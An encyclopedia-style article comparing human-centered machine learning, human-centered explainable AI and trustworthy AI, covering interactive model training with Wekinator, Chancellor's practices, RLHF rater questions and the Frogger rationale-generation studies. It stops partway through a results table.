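# Human-centered explainable AI, trustworthy AI and human-centered machine learning compared

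## What the three agendas are and where they came from

Human-centered machine learning (HCML), human-centered explainable AI (HCXAI) and trustworthy AI are three research agendas concerned with the place of people in artificial intelligence (AI). HCML researchers study how people shape the models that computers derive from data. HCXAI researchers study the explanations that particular people need from such models. Trustworthy AI is a program of research and policy on what a system and its makers must show before anyone should rely on it. The founding texts appeared between 2016 and 2020. Some writers group the agendas under human-centered AI (HCAI), the approach of designing AI around human needs, abilities and control.

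Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, describe a scenario relevant to all three agendas. In a large American hospital, software sets the order in which radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, review their cases during a shift. A bad order may only delay a report, but it may also cause an emergency trauma patient to go unnoticed. The scenario draws partly on Ehsan and Riedl's work with teams of radiologists, but they did not test such a product.

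At least five people have a stake in the list. The radiologist works from it. The patient never sees it, but it affects how long they wait. The hospital manager chose it and is responsible for meeting the department's deadlines, the developer built it and can change it, and the regulator decides what evidence a hospital needs before using it. Ehsan and Riedl also mention insurers and ask whether the values of insurers, administrators and radiologists conflict.

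### Learned models and post-hoc explanations

Software of this kind typically contains a learned model, a mathematical function whose settings a computer has worked out from examples. In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules. Gillies, Fiebrink and colleagues (2016) point out in *Human-Centered Machine Learning* that to recognize faces by writing rules, a programmer would have to work out what makes something a face and write that as code. With machine learning, the programmer supplies a large collection of face images instead. This helps most with tasks that people can do or demonstrate but cannot spell out.

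Suppose the hospital holds many thousands of old scans, each with a record $y$ of how urgent the case turned out to be. The developer picks a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. For a scan $x$ the function gives an urgency score $f_\theta(x)$. Training starts from arbitrary parameters, compares the scores with the records, and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to shrink the average error over the $n$ old scans:

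$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far a score is from the record. When the error stops falling, the developer stops adjusting $\theta$, and the software sorts new scans by their scores.

Nobody wrote a rule for ranking the cases, so a radiologist who wants to know why one case ranks above another has no rule to look up. This hardly matters with a small model. If the score were three points for suspected bleeding, two for arrival through the emergency department and a tenth of a point for each hour of waiting, anyone could check the sum. A neural network that works from the pixels of a scan can have millions of parameters in successive layers, each layer computing on the results of the one before, and hardly any single parameter corresponds to something a radiologist would recognize. Such a model is commonly called a black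 box, because even a printout of every parameter would not explain the score to its developer. This matters in practice because, if most urgent patients in the old records were scanned on a portable machine, the score may respond to traces of the machine instead of signs of injury, and the average error would not reveal it.

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of research that tries to make such models understandable. A literature review, *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), traces its formal beginning to DARPA, the research agency of the US military, in 2017. A developer can choose a model simple enough to read, or keep the complicated one and add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output produced afterward, separately from the computation that made it. One widely used method blanks out small patches of the scan at the top of the list, in many different combinations,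 and runs each altered copy through the model to see how the score changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model for images close to this one, and colors in the patches with the largest weights. The radiologist sees a highlighted region, but the highlighting describes the approximation, which may not match the model well.

Ehsan and Riedl's own system relied even less on the inner workings of the model it explained. They trained an AI agent to play *Frogger*, the arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river, and then trained a separate neural network to put the agent's moves into words. For the later version, 60 people played the game and talked through what they did, which produced more than 2,000 pairs of moves and remarks for training. The network's sentences therefore resemble what a person might have said after making the same move. Ehsan and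 Riedl state that the method trades an accurate view of the agent's decision process for speed. In one configuration, the explaining network received the whole screen while the agent used only a seven-by-seven window of squares, so an explanation could mention a truck that had played no part in the move.

That configuration separates two qualities that are easy to confuse. A faithful explanation correctly reports what drove the output, while a plausible one convinces people but may not be faithful.

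### Human-centered design and sociotechnical systems

The agendas inherit most of their methods from human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that suit them. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, writes that operators had to adapt to machines through skill and training before the Second World War, and that designers began to fit machines to operators afterwards. In this account, people had to adapt to the machine again during the personal computer boom of the 1980s, because developers designed mainly for experts. Human-centered design emerged in response. Its practitioners study the people and their task, build a prototype, watch people use it, revise it and repeat the process. Pyae (2025), in *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, finds earlier roots in the 1960s work of J. C. R. Licklider and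 Douglas Engelbart on computers that would extend human abilities.

Understanding the hospital, though, requires looking beyond one person at one screen. A sociotechnical system is a technology considered together with the people, organizations and rules around it. The idea goes back to Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, who in 1951 described how new machinery had broken up the working groups of British coal miners. Xu calls the resulting principle joint optimization, which means that designers should improve the social and technical sides together because gains on one side can undo the other. For example, two radiologists with the same list and the same highlighted scans will probably use the list differently if only one must justify every departure from it to a manager, and no study of the model would show why.

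Ehsan and Riedl report something similar from their continuing work with engineers who buy cloud-computing capacity on an AI system's advice. The organization's culture strongly affected people's confidence in acting on the advice, however good the system's technical explanations were. They give no figures, so this is only a field observation, but observations like it pushed them toward a sociotechnical view.

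### Three origins

Human-centered machine learning is a set of practices that give human and social concerns the same weight as technical ones when building, evaluating, deploying and criticizing learned models. This definition follows the computer scientist Stevie Chancellor. Practitioners treat choosing data, labels and goals as human work that deserves study and good tools.

The name came into wider use through a workshop at the 2016 CHI conference, the main international meeting on HCI. The organizers, Gillies and colleagues, objected to picturing machine learning as algorithms working by themselves on passively collected data, a view that leaves out the people who gather the data, tune the algorithms and decide what to model. In the hospital, somebody had to define "urgent" in the old records, for example as needing surgery that day, dying within a week or belonging to a department with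 a strict deadline, and each definition yields a different list.

Several of the organizers worked on music, gesture and animation, which is reflected in their main focus on non-experts who want to make something with machine learning. They also expected trouble between machine learning and HCI, because the mathematical theory of machine learning has difficulty representing what they called the "messy, qualitative realities" of HCI. In *Introduction to TiiS Special Issue on Human-Centred Machine Learning*, Fiebrink and Gillies (2018) present the journal issue that followed as a continuation of the workshop.

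Human-centered explainable AI is an approach to designing explanations around the needs, values and social setting of the people who receive them. Its proponents hold that nobody can judge an explanation without knowing who it is for.

Ehsan and Riedl introduced the term "human-centered explainable AI" in their 2020 paper. They thought research on explainable AI had concentrated on the model and neglected the question "explainable to whom?" In their example, a self-driving car's engineer and passenger may need different explanations of the same swerve. For the hospital's list, the developer may want to know whether the type of scanner affects the score, the radiologist whether to open case 15 before case 14, and the patient why the wait took four hours. Ehsan and Riedl drew on the AI researcher Phil Agre's critical technical practice, the habit of questioning a field's own core assumptions.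 Human-centered explainable AI has grown quickly, and *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Hughes, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviews the many papers that propose principles for it.

Trustworthy AI is the research and policy program that sets out the properties and assurances that would justify relying on an AI system. It is more about trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system or those behind it, than about trust, which is a person's willingness to depend on the system despite the risk.

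The trustworthy AI agenda came from the European Commission, which set up an independent High-Level Expert Group in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment (Smuha, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). A first draft of the guidelines in December 2018 drew more than 500 comments, and the final text, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019), appeared on 8 April 2019. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and spelled this out in seven requirements that run from human oversight to accountability. In July 2020 it added a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. The agendas overlapped from the start, because the group called for explanations "adapted to the stakeholder concerned" a year before Ehsan and Riedl's paper.

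### Human-centered AI as the umbrella

The best-known account of the umbrella term comes from Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) criticizes a scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the human. On this scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman replaces it with two axes, one for computer automation and one for human control, so that a design can score high on both.

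| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | piano, bicycle | elevator, camera |
| **Low human control** | clock, mousetrap, land mine | airbag, pacemaker |

Shneiderman usually aims for the top right, where he expects systems to be "reliable, safe and trustworthy". He prefers "trustworthy" to "trusted" because people trust some systems that do not deserve it. The other corners suit some purposes. An airbag must open before anyone could approve it, and a pianist plays for the sake of playing. But too much automation can be dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic flight-control system that depended on a single sensor. The manual did not mention the system, and pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control can also kill, so some railways fit trains with equipment that stops drivers from taking curves too fast.

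Shneiderman argues from cases like these, not from measurements of the two axes. The cases refute the idea that automation *must* reduce control, but they are less helpful for placing a new design on the axes. The radiologists' list is clearly high on automation, but its position on the control axis is debatable, because the software may let a radiologist move any case while the workload leaves no time to reconsider the order. The control axis also measures only the operator's control. A patient whose scan has dropped to the bottom of the list has no control, however good the radiologist's controls are.

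Xu's handbook chapter catalogs 16 methods under this umbrella, sorted into five groups. It places HCML and HCXAI in the same group, "human-centered computing", along with computer models of human thought. Xu mentions trustworthy AI with the guiding principles instead of listing it as a method, but much of its substance appears in a separate group of methods for risk management and governance. This makes sense, since a requirement such as accountability describes a result, while HCML and HCXAI are ways of working toward results. The distinction between HCML and HCXAI is much less clear. Xu defines HCML partly by its aim of making models understandable, which is also the stated aim of HCXAI, and lists transparency and ethical alignment as guiding principles for both.

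People under the umbrella also disagree about whether AI can be a collaborator. Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates or collaborators and that designers who think of them that way blur human responsibility. Xu accepts AI as a possible collaborator, provided that humans lead and keep final authority. Generative AI, which produces text and images on request, has since unsettled the parent field, HCI, too. *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?* (Rogers, Churchill and colleagues, 2026), written for a panel at CHI in April 2026, describes HCI as facing a crisis over how and when to use AI in its own research and practice.

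### What the literature maps found

Two teams have tried to map this research by collecting and sorting papers. In *What is Human-Centered about Human-Centered AI?*, Capel and Brereton (2023) gathered peer-reviewed work that used the term "human-centered artificial intelligence", "human-centered machine learning" (HCML) or a variant. They found "considerable ambiguity" about what it means to frame, design and evaluate such AI. According to Xu, they covered more than 250 studies, which fell into four themes: explainable AI, human-centered ways of designing and evaluating AI, teams of humans and AI, and ethical AI. They treated HCML as a name for the whole field in their search, whereas Xu lists it as one of 16 methods.

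Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI*, added the terms "ethical AI" and "responsible AI" and searched four conferences. CHI and CSCW are long-established HCI conferences, and AIES and FAccT are newer ones on the ethics of AI. After screening, they kept 164 papers. Governance came up in 94 of them, fairness in 71, explainability in 41, human flourishing in 23, privacy in 19 and security in 10; a paper could count under several themes. Papers from the ethics conferences concentrated on governance and fairness, while those from the HCI conferences covered a wider range of themes.

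Both teams found papers by the terms their authors used, and neither searched for "trustworthy AI". A paper that used only that term would be missing from both maps, so the counts don't measure the size of that literature. The maps do suggest that communities use different words for similar work. Explainability and ethics are major themes under either set of search terms, and Xu remarks that ethical, fair and responsible AI have much in common. A team that checks whether radiologists on the night shift understand why a case was ranked first on the list could publish the same result as HCML or HCXAI, or present it to a regulator as evidence of transparency.

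Even the meaning of the shared adjective, "human-centered", is unsettled. Pyae collected 81 definitions of human-centered AI, extracted 78 attributes from them, cut these to 26 with the help of 15 experts, and asked 120 practitioners to rate the importance of each on a seven-point scale. "Human values" had the highest average, at 5.91. "Human control", one of Shneiderman's two axes, was in the second tier, at 5.38. A difference of half a point among volunteers recruited through email and social media is weak evidence for a ranking. The spread of the answers is more informative, because the practitioners disagreed more about control (a standard deviation of 1.45) than about values (1.08).

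## Human-centered machine learning: people shaping the model

The older strand of HCML grew out of interactive machine learning, in which a person repeatedly gives a model examples or corrections, sees the result and adjusts. Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen named the method in 2003. With their program, Crayons, people built an image classifier by checking its output, adding examples where it went wrong and retraining it. The wider strand includes decisions made outside this interactive process, such as whether to build a model at all.

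### Teaching by example

Rebecca Fiebrink, an organizer of the 2016 workshop, had built a program called Wekinator as a doctoral student at Princeton. It helps people who design electronic instruments create the function that turns sensor readings into sound. Michelle Nagai's instrument, for example, has 28 light sensors in a piece of tree bark, and their noisy readings control up to 15 properties of the sound. Writing such a function by hand is slow even for an expert programmer. With Wekinator, as Fiebrink explains in *Interactive Machine Learning for Music*, the designer demonstrates some movements and pairs each with a sound, and a learning algorithm works out the function.

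Suppose a musician wants an open hand to start the drums and a fist to stop them. A webcam program reports the width and height of the hand in centimeters. The musician records two open hands, measuring (8, 10) and (9, 10), and two fists, measuring (5, 6) and (5, 5), and then chooses the nearest-neighbor algorithm. With this algorithm, training only means storing the examples. A new hand $x$ gets the label $y$ of whichever stored example $x_i$ is closest:

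$$\hat{y}(x) = y_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \lVert x - x_i \rVert$$

The musician tries it out, and it works until their wrist turns a little. The open hand now looks narrower to the camera, measuring (5, 8), and the drums stop. Fiebrink mentions this kind of failure.

| Stored example | Label | Distance from the turned hand |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 10) | open hand | 3.6 |
| (9, 10) | open hand | 4.5 |
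| (5, 6) | fist | 2.0 |
| (5, 5) | fist | 3.0 |

The closest example is a fist. To correct this, the musician records the turned hand as a third example of an open hand and retrains, which takes a few seconds at most. Another turned hand, at (4, 8), is now 1.0 from the new example and 2.2 from the nearest fist, so the drums keep playing. However, a fist that measures (5, 7) is now exactly halfway between an open-hand example and a fist example, so the musician should test the fists again. The musician might add more examples or just learn to keep the wrist straight.

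Throughout this loop, the musician chooses each next example. In active learning, a related technique, the algorithm picks an unlabeled example for a person to label. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a 2026 mathematical review, treats who chooses the example as a more informative question than which of the two methods a whole application belongs to. For Gillies and colleagues, the answer determines whether the computer takes part in a human design process or the human merely serves an algorithmic one.

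### How musicians judged their models

*Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011) describes three studies of people using Wekinator. Seven composers met weekly for ten weeks, 21 students used it for a course assignment, and a professional cellist built eight classifiers for a bow fitted with sensors. The students and the cellist retrained about four times per task on average, usually after changing the training examples rather than the algorithm.

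Wekinator users could check a model by cross-validation or by playing the instrument. In cross-validation, the standard method, the software holds back some examples, trains on the rest, tests on the ones it held back, and repeats this until it has tested on every example. The composers never used cross-validation, and the students used it once per task on average but tried the model directly almost five times.

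The musician with the drums would have learned little from cross-validation. When any one of the four original examples is held back, its nearest neighbor has the right label, so the model scores 100 percent despite the problem with the turned wrist. Cross-validation was also a poor guide for the cellist, who rated every version of every model from 1 to 10. Fiebrink and colleagues later compared these ratings with cross-validation accuracy. In four of the six tasks with at least three versions to compare, the correlation was negative, between −0.44 and −0.74. In one of the four, all the examples of one class had the wrong label, so the model learned the data easily but was useless. In the others, the cellist had probably varied something else along with the stroke, such as the string, and the model had learned to respond to that.

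Correlations over so few versions are unreliable, but the faults behind them were real, and the cellist found and fixed those faults by playing. The hospital model that responds to traces of a portable scanner has a similar fault. In both cases the held-back examples contain the same flaw as the training examples, so testing on them cannot reveal it.

The users also changed their own plans. Twelve students switched to different gestures after a first attempt failed or after the model did something unexpectedly useful. The cellist's software kept confusing two bouncing bow strokes, ricochet and spiccato, which led the cellist to realize that the spiccato needed work. Improving it made both the model and the sound better. Some composers added examples to make a model more complicated because they wanted an instrument that could surprise them.

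None of the three studies had a comparison group, and the researchers were studying their own software. The studies are good evidence of how people work when they can retrain a model in seconds, but they don't establish that working this way produces better models than other methods.

### The objection to the usual picture

The 2016 workshop based its argument on observations like these. Gillies and colleagues argued that in practice people change not only the parameters $\theta$ but also everything that the formula for training the hospital's model holds fixed, including the examples and their labels. A person designing a gesture classifier may add gestures, drop them or switch sensors along the way, whereas theorists usually assume a definite concept for the model to learn. Wekinator users also deliberately break the common theoretical assumption that examples are independent draws from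 the same distribution as future inputs. They place examples close to the boundary between two gestures, where a few are as useful as many elsewhere. If users also care which mistakes the model makes, accuracy on held-back examples is not enough to determine which model is best.

Gillies and colleagues called this process co-adaptive because the person changes the model and also adapts to it. They wanted tools to help people compare alternatives, find out why a model had failed to learn something, and recognize what it could never learn.

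Two years later, Fiebrink and Gillies added the work of putting a model's output to use, and included the people it affects. One of the nine papers in their journal issue shows how a human goal can change the algorithm. Bongjun Kim and Bryan Pardo wanted to help people mark where a certain sound occurs in a long recording. Their system presented the passages most likely to contain the sound so that the person could confirm them quickly, which doubled the speed of annotation. Conventional active learning would instead have selected the passages most ambiguous to the model, to improve its automatic annotation.

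Fiebrink describes several limits of the loop. It suits someone who knows what the model should do, can produce examples of it and can recognize a mistake. It is a poor fit for a model that must serve many different people, or for a relationship too complicated to learn from a few dozen examples. Most of these limits apply to the radiologists' list. A radiologist cannot produce new scans of brain hemorrhages on demand to fill a gap in the data, may not learn for days whether a case was urgent, and shares the list with colleagues who use other scanners.

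Researchers have since extended the loop to people who teach in words as well as by demonstration. In *InterPReT* (2026), laypeople train an agent with instructions, which change the structure of its policy (the function that selects its actions), and with demonstrations, which set the weights inside that structure. In a user study, the resulting agents handled unfamiliar settings better. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) applies a similar cycle to language models, with a set of test cases that grows as the user refines the model's behavior. *PILOT* (2025) applies it to social media feeds and examines how users notice that the system has misinterpreted their wishes and what they need to correct the error.

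People may find a system easy to correct and still miss its mistakes, so the ease they report is a poor substitute for checking what the system learned. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system joint physical activities by acting them out and talking through them. Eighteen said it was easy to correct what the system had learned. The participants' feedback made the resulting programs about 17 percent more complete, but the gain in correctness of about 7 percent was small enough to be chance. Most participants had time for only one round of feedback, so more rounds might have helped.

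### Chancellor's definition and five practices

A person can follow every step of this loop correctly and still build a system that should not have been built. In *Towards Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, Chancellor (2022) wanted a definition of HCML that would cover that possibility. Some researchers had defined HCML only by its values, above all fairness and justice, others only by its methods, such as interviews and observation, and others only by its application domains, such as health.

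Chancellor objects that all three definitions leave out what it means to be human-centered. The developer of the hospital's list, for example, could announce a commitment to fairness and never check whether some groups of patients wait longer. The developer could also interview ten radiologists and ignore what they said, or point out that radiology is a branch of medicine. Each of these would satisfy one of the definitions without changing the software. The definitions can also exclude too much, such as an audit of the list for racial disparities that uses only the hospital's records, because the auditor has interviewed nobody and built nothing.

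Chancellor connects values with methods by borrowing two questions from Susan Gasson, who wrote in 2003 that designers should ask both what they can produce and what they should produce. Chancellor's definition therefore pairs technical innovation with "an equivalent focus on human and social concerns." Chancellor prefers practices to values because people can act on practices, and proposes five of them.

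The first is to make sure that machine learning is the right approach. Chancellor's team once considered a model that would keep graphic posts about mental health away from content moderators. The model would not have changed the moderators' unsafe working conditions or their pay, and the idea rested on the assumption that moderators should not see such posts. Chancellor recommends asking people what they need before any engineering starts. In the hospital, if scans pile up because only one radiologist covers the night shift, putting the scans in a better order only changes which patients wait.

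Chancellor treats refusal as part of HCML, which allows for the possibility that nobody should build the model. The developers may decide against a project, or a community may reject it. This is the most distinctive part of the proposal, because work in the interactive strand is based on the assumption that somebody wants the model. It is also the least developed part, since Chancellor does not say who may refuse on a community's behalf or what should happen when its members disagree.

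Second, developers should treat a problem statement as a position someone has taken. Developers who build a model to predict criminality from police photographs assume that the people in such photographs are the criminals, and that faces contain information about crime. Both claims depend on whom the police arrest and what the law forbids. Developers also take a position when they choose what "urgent" means in the hospital's old records. Chancellor asks teams to write down their assumptions and the experiences that led to them.

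The third practice is to consider people other than the user, since a face-recognition camera at an airport also captures passersby. The fourth is to credit other disciplines as equal contributors. A sociologist's study of how radiologists hand over cases between shifts would then count as a research contribution to the field, and the sociologist might get a post in a computer science department.

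The last practice is to anticipate failures that error rates do not capture, and to study the system in use to see whom they affect and how those people cope. Chancellor's example is language software that handles African American English badly. This is a technical failure, but it also reflects a decision about whose speech had priority. In the hospital, radiologists might start keeping a private list of cases they don't trust the software to rank. The model's accuracy would stay the same, so someone would have to visit the department to learn about the list.

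### First hard case: mental illness and social media

Chancellor has worked since 2014 on models that detect signs of mental illness in social media posts. In a simple project of this kind, researchers collect posts, label each author as ill or not ill, and train a classifier to predict the label. Every such project would count as human-centered under the domain definition, because mental health is a human concern. Most would not count under the methods definition if the researchers never spoke to anyone, and whether they counted under the values definition would depend on what the researchers wrote in their introduction.

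Under Chancellor's definition, the answer depends on details such as how the label is defined. Chancellor admits to having sometimes framed a diagnosis as a binary state, which leaves out relapse, recovery and the states in between. This makes the prediction task easier, but it affects any system built on the model and, through it, people's lives. A developer who follows the five practices would also ask what happens after a positive prediction, because the same classifier could be used to offer someone help from a clinic or to send a warning to their employer.

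Suppose two teams train identical models. One takes the labels from hashtags, reports the accuracy and publishes. The other works out the labels with clinicians and people who have had the illness, is prepared to drop the project if they object, and decides who may see a prediction. Only the second team has done HCML, because the term describes how people work rather than the finished product. Chancellor concludes that if classifying mental illness distorts how people define or diagnose it, developers may need to change the training data or give up on machine learning for this purpose.

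### Second hard case: paid raters and language models

Training a language model involves a great deal of human judgment. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly refine it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the simplest version into four steps. First, raters rank different responses by some criterion, such as harmlessness. Second, the developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same response. Third, they use the results to train a separate model, the reward model, to score any response. Fourth, they adjust the language model so that it tends to produce responses with higher scores.

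Many datasets for this purpose assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers response $A$ to response $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If $A$ scores one point higher than $B$, raters should choose $A$ about 73 percent of the time. The formula has one score per response and no term for the rater. If 73 percent of raters prefer $A$ and the rest find it offensive, the reward model gives $A$ a one-point lead.

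The raters supply examples, as Wekinator users do, but have hardly any of those users' control. The developers decide which responses to compare and by what criterion, and a rater typically cannot try the retrained model or revise an earlier answer in light of it. In the terms of Gillies and colleagues, these people serve an algorithmic process. Rater pools can also be small. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Peking University hired 28 raters for one widely used safety dataset. Larger pools can still be skewed. More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to the OpenAssistant dataset, but 89 percent of the raters identified as male, and their median age was 26.

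Whether this matters depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can then overrule them freely. They may provide *evidence* about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority*, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. A pool of 28 employees could be adequate for the first role but would not be for the third. The raters' role also affects quality control. Developers who discard raters for disagreeing with the company's answers are treating them as extensions of the company, regardless of what the developers say about human values.

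The ratings may not express preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no settled opinion about, or gave different answers when the wording changed. When they removed inconsistent raters from two existing datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right, since consistent people may differ from inconsistent ones in other ways. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that many comparisons capture real preferences, especially those between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one. But results that depend so heavily on which raters are included are weak evidence of what people want.

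Paying people for their preferences is therefore not enough to make a project HCML. A developer could get closer by deciding what role raters have, recruiting them to fit it, and considering the workers who read disturbing material to make the model safer. Some projects have taken steps in this direction. PRISM, a dataset project that began at the University of Oxford, recruited raters from 33 underrepresented countries. Ziems and colleagues argue that human concerns belong at every stage, from the choice of data to deployment, and that a round of feedback near the end cannot make up for neglecting them earlier.

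Developers can also change the kind of feedback they ask people for. For *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025), 21 professional designers commented on computer-generated screen layouts, sketched on them or revised them directly, much as they would at work. The researchers converted this feedback into training data, which produced better models than rankings did. The best model beat a larger proprietary one in blind comparisons. The designers' labels also agreed with one another far more than rankings usually do. This suggests that the ranking format loses some of what people know, though the result may not carry over to questions such as whether a joke is offensive, because layout is a craft with recognized experts.

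### Does the definition exclude anything?

One objection to Chancellor's definition is that it is too broad, since nearly all training data comes from people in some way, nearly every model affects someone, and the definition covers critics as well as builders. Chancellor reports that colleagues raised versions of this objection. They asked whether it would count as human-centered machine learning to work with human-generated data, interview users, or point out racial disparities without building anything.

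The objection has some force because work called HCML varies so widely. Apple's 2024 workshop on HCML defined it as designing technology that "prioritizes the needs and values of the people using it", which is narrower than Chancellor's definition because it mentions only users. Even so, the program included headphones that pick out one speaker's voice, a map of sidewalk obstacles with 1.7 million labels, software that learns a hand gesture from one demonstration, and methods for compressing models to fit on a device. Fiebrink and Gillies had already described HCML's problems and methods as widely diverse, and wondered whether the lack of a common method meant the field was immature.

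Chancellor replies that whether a piece of work qualifies depends on how people conceived, carried out and evaluated it. By that standard, the definition does exclude some work. The police-photograph model fails because its makers never examined their assumption about who is a criminal, and the first of the two mental-health teams fails because it considered only accuracy. Compressing a model could pass or fail, depending on whether the engineers asked who would lose accuracy.

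The reply is less successful on borderline cases. "Equivalent focus" has no unit of measurement, so two reasonable reviewers could read the same project history and disagree about whether the human side got equal attention. Reviewers may also lack a full history, because published papers often leave out the interviews that changed nothing and the objections that the team overruled. The definition works better as a set of questions for a team to ask itself than as a test for outsiders to apply.

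## Human-centered explainable AI: explanations for particular people

Most people who depend on a learned model had no part in making it. Unlike a Wekinator user, a radiologist who starts a shift with a list of cases ranked by a model cannot add examples and retrain it. Before deciding whether to follow the order, the radiologist may want to know why case 15 is at the top. HCXAI researchers study what makes a good explanation for different people.

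### Explainable to whom?

Ehsan and Riedl start with the person asking for an explanation. An explanation answers a why-question, and whether it succeeds depends on what that person already knows and wants to do next. For example, a developer who learns that the model's scores depend on the type of scanner can retrain the model, but a patient cannot act on that fact. Ehsan and Riedl therefore ask whether the "ability" in "explainability" belongs to the model, the person interpreting it, or the two together.

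*Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI*, by Koch and Fortes Rey, compares two explanations of an online store's suggestion. A conventional one lists the inputs, such as the shopper's device, earlier purchases and other websites visited. A human-centered one describes how the item fits the current search, works with things the shopper owns and compares with the alternatives. The second is more useful to the shopper. But usefulness to the recipient can't be the only standard, because the store could write the second explanation without consulting the model, and then it would be hard to distinguish from advertising.

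Ehsan and Riedl thought that researchers had neglected the recipient because of assumptions they rarely examined. Phil Agre's critical technical practice, set out in the 1997 book *Computation and Human Experience*, gave them a procedure for finding such assumptions:

1. Identify the core metaphors and assumptions of a field.
2. Notice what people leave out when they work within them.
3. Move what they left out to the center of attention.
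4. Develop technology and practices that embody it.

Agre had applied this to the AI of the time, whose researchers mostly pictured intelligence as abstract reasoning. He moved the body and its surroundings to the center, which helped start research on how agents act within a situation.

Ehsan and Riedl argue that explainable AI assumes explainability is a problem about models, which leaves out the people. They also question designing explanations to win acceptance. The hospital's software will sometimes rank cases badly, so perhaps its explanations should encourage radiologists to reflect and even to doubt. Ehsan and Riedl admit that they don't know how to evaluate such explanations, or which rankings call for doubt. For the fourth step, they suggest participatory design, in which future users share decisions with the designers, and value-sensitive design, in which designers find out whose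 values a system affects and where they conflict. Both are slow, and in a hospital they need the agreement of staff at several levels.

### The *Frogger* studies

Ehsan and Riedl came to this position through their experiments with *Frogger*, which started from the technical question of whether software could put an agent's moves into plain English.

The agent learned the game by tabular Q-learning. In this method, the software keeps a table with a number $Q(s,a)$ for each situation $s$ and each action $a$, which estimates how much reward will follow. After training, the agent looks up its situation and takes the action with the highest number:

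$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

If the table holds 7.1 for a step to the right and 6.4 for a step forward, the frog goes right. A literal explanation would be that "right" had the highest value. This is true, but a layperson would learn almost nothing from it.

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, took a different approach. They started from the observation that people often lack conscious access to the causes of their own behavior and make up a plausible reason when asked, yet others still learn something from the answer. They therefore wanted to imitate the reasons that human players give. They first called the method rationalization and later renamed it rationale generation, partly because "rationalization" suggests making excuses.

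For the first round, 12 people on three continents thought aloud while playing and then matched their remarks to their moves, which produced 225 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules for which sentences suit which moves, and generated the training sentences from it. They then trained an encoder-decoder network, a design common in machine translation. The encoder takes in the move and the situations before and after it as a string of symbols, and the decoder generates a sentence word by word.

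On moves not used in training, the network's sentence matched the correct rule 78, 69 and 80 percent of the time on three maps with different numbers of obstacles. Always choosing the most common rule would have succeeded 17 to 20 percent of the time. A sentence counted as a match if it fitted what the grammar produced for that move. The researchers did not check the sentences against the Q-values.

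They also showed 53 adults videos of three robots making identical moves, and asked them to imagine sheltering under a protective dome while the robots fetched their food. One robot gave the generated rationales, one announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed only numerical values. Participants ranked the rationales as the most satisfying and the numbers as the least. One participant wrote that the first robot "felt like a friend rather than a robot," while another complained that it talked too much.

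For the second round, in *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) dropped the grammar and trained on players' own words. After every move, the game paused for ten seconds and switched on the microphone. Software transcribed what the player said, and the player could correct the text. This produced more than 2,000 pairs from 60 people.

The researchers built two versions of the explaining network. The focused-view version received only the agent's seven-by-seven window. The complete-view version received the whole board, with a fifth of the squares randomly blanked out during training to keep the network from learning coincidental patterns. The focused-view version tended to produce short remarks about the next step, such as that the path ahead was clear, while the complete-view version produced longer ones about keeping to the center to have time to react to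 cars from either side. Some sentences had errors like "law" for "log," probably from the automatic transcription.

In a first study, 128 people rated rationales for five moves. For each move they saw one rationale from the network, the human remark that three researchers had picked as the best, and one drawn at random from the players' remarks. They judged how much each rationale gave them confidence in the agent, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it. Both versions of the network scored higher than the random remarks and lower than the best human ones on all four measures. The researchers acknowledge that the random remarks were a weak baseline, because many had nothing to do with the move on screen.

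A second study compared the two versions directly. Most of its 65 participants preferred the complete view in all three situations.

| Situation | Preferred focused view | Preferred complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the agent's ability | 15 | 48 |
| A companion robot has made a mistake | 17 | 46 |
| A companion robot has done something unexpected but not wrong | 18 | 45 |

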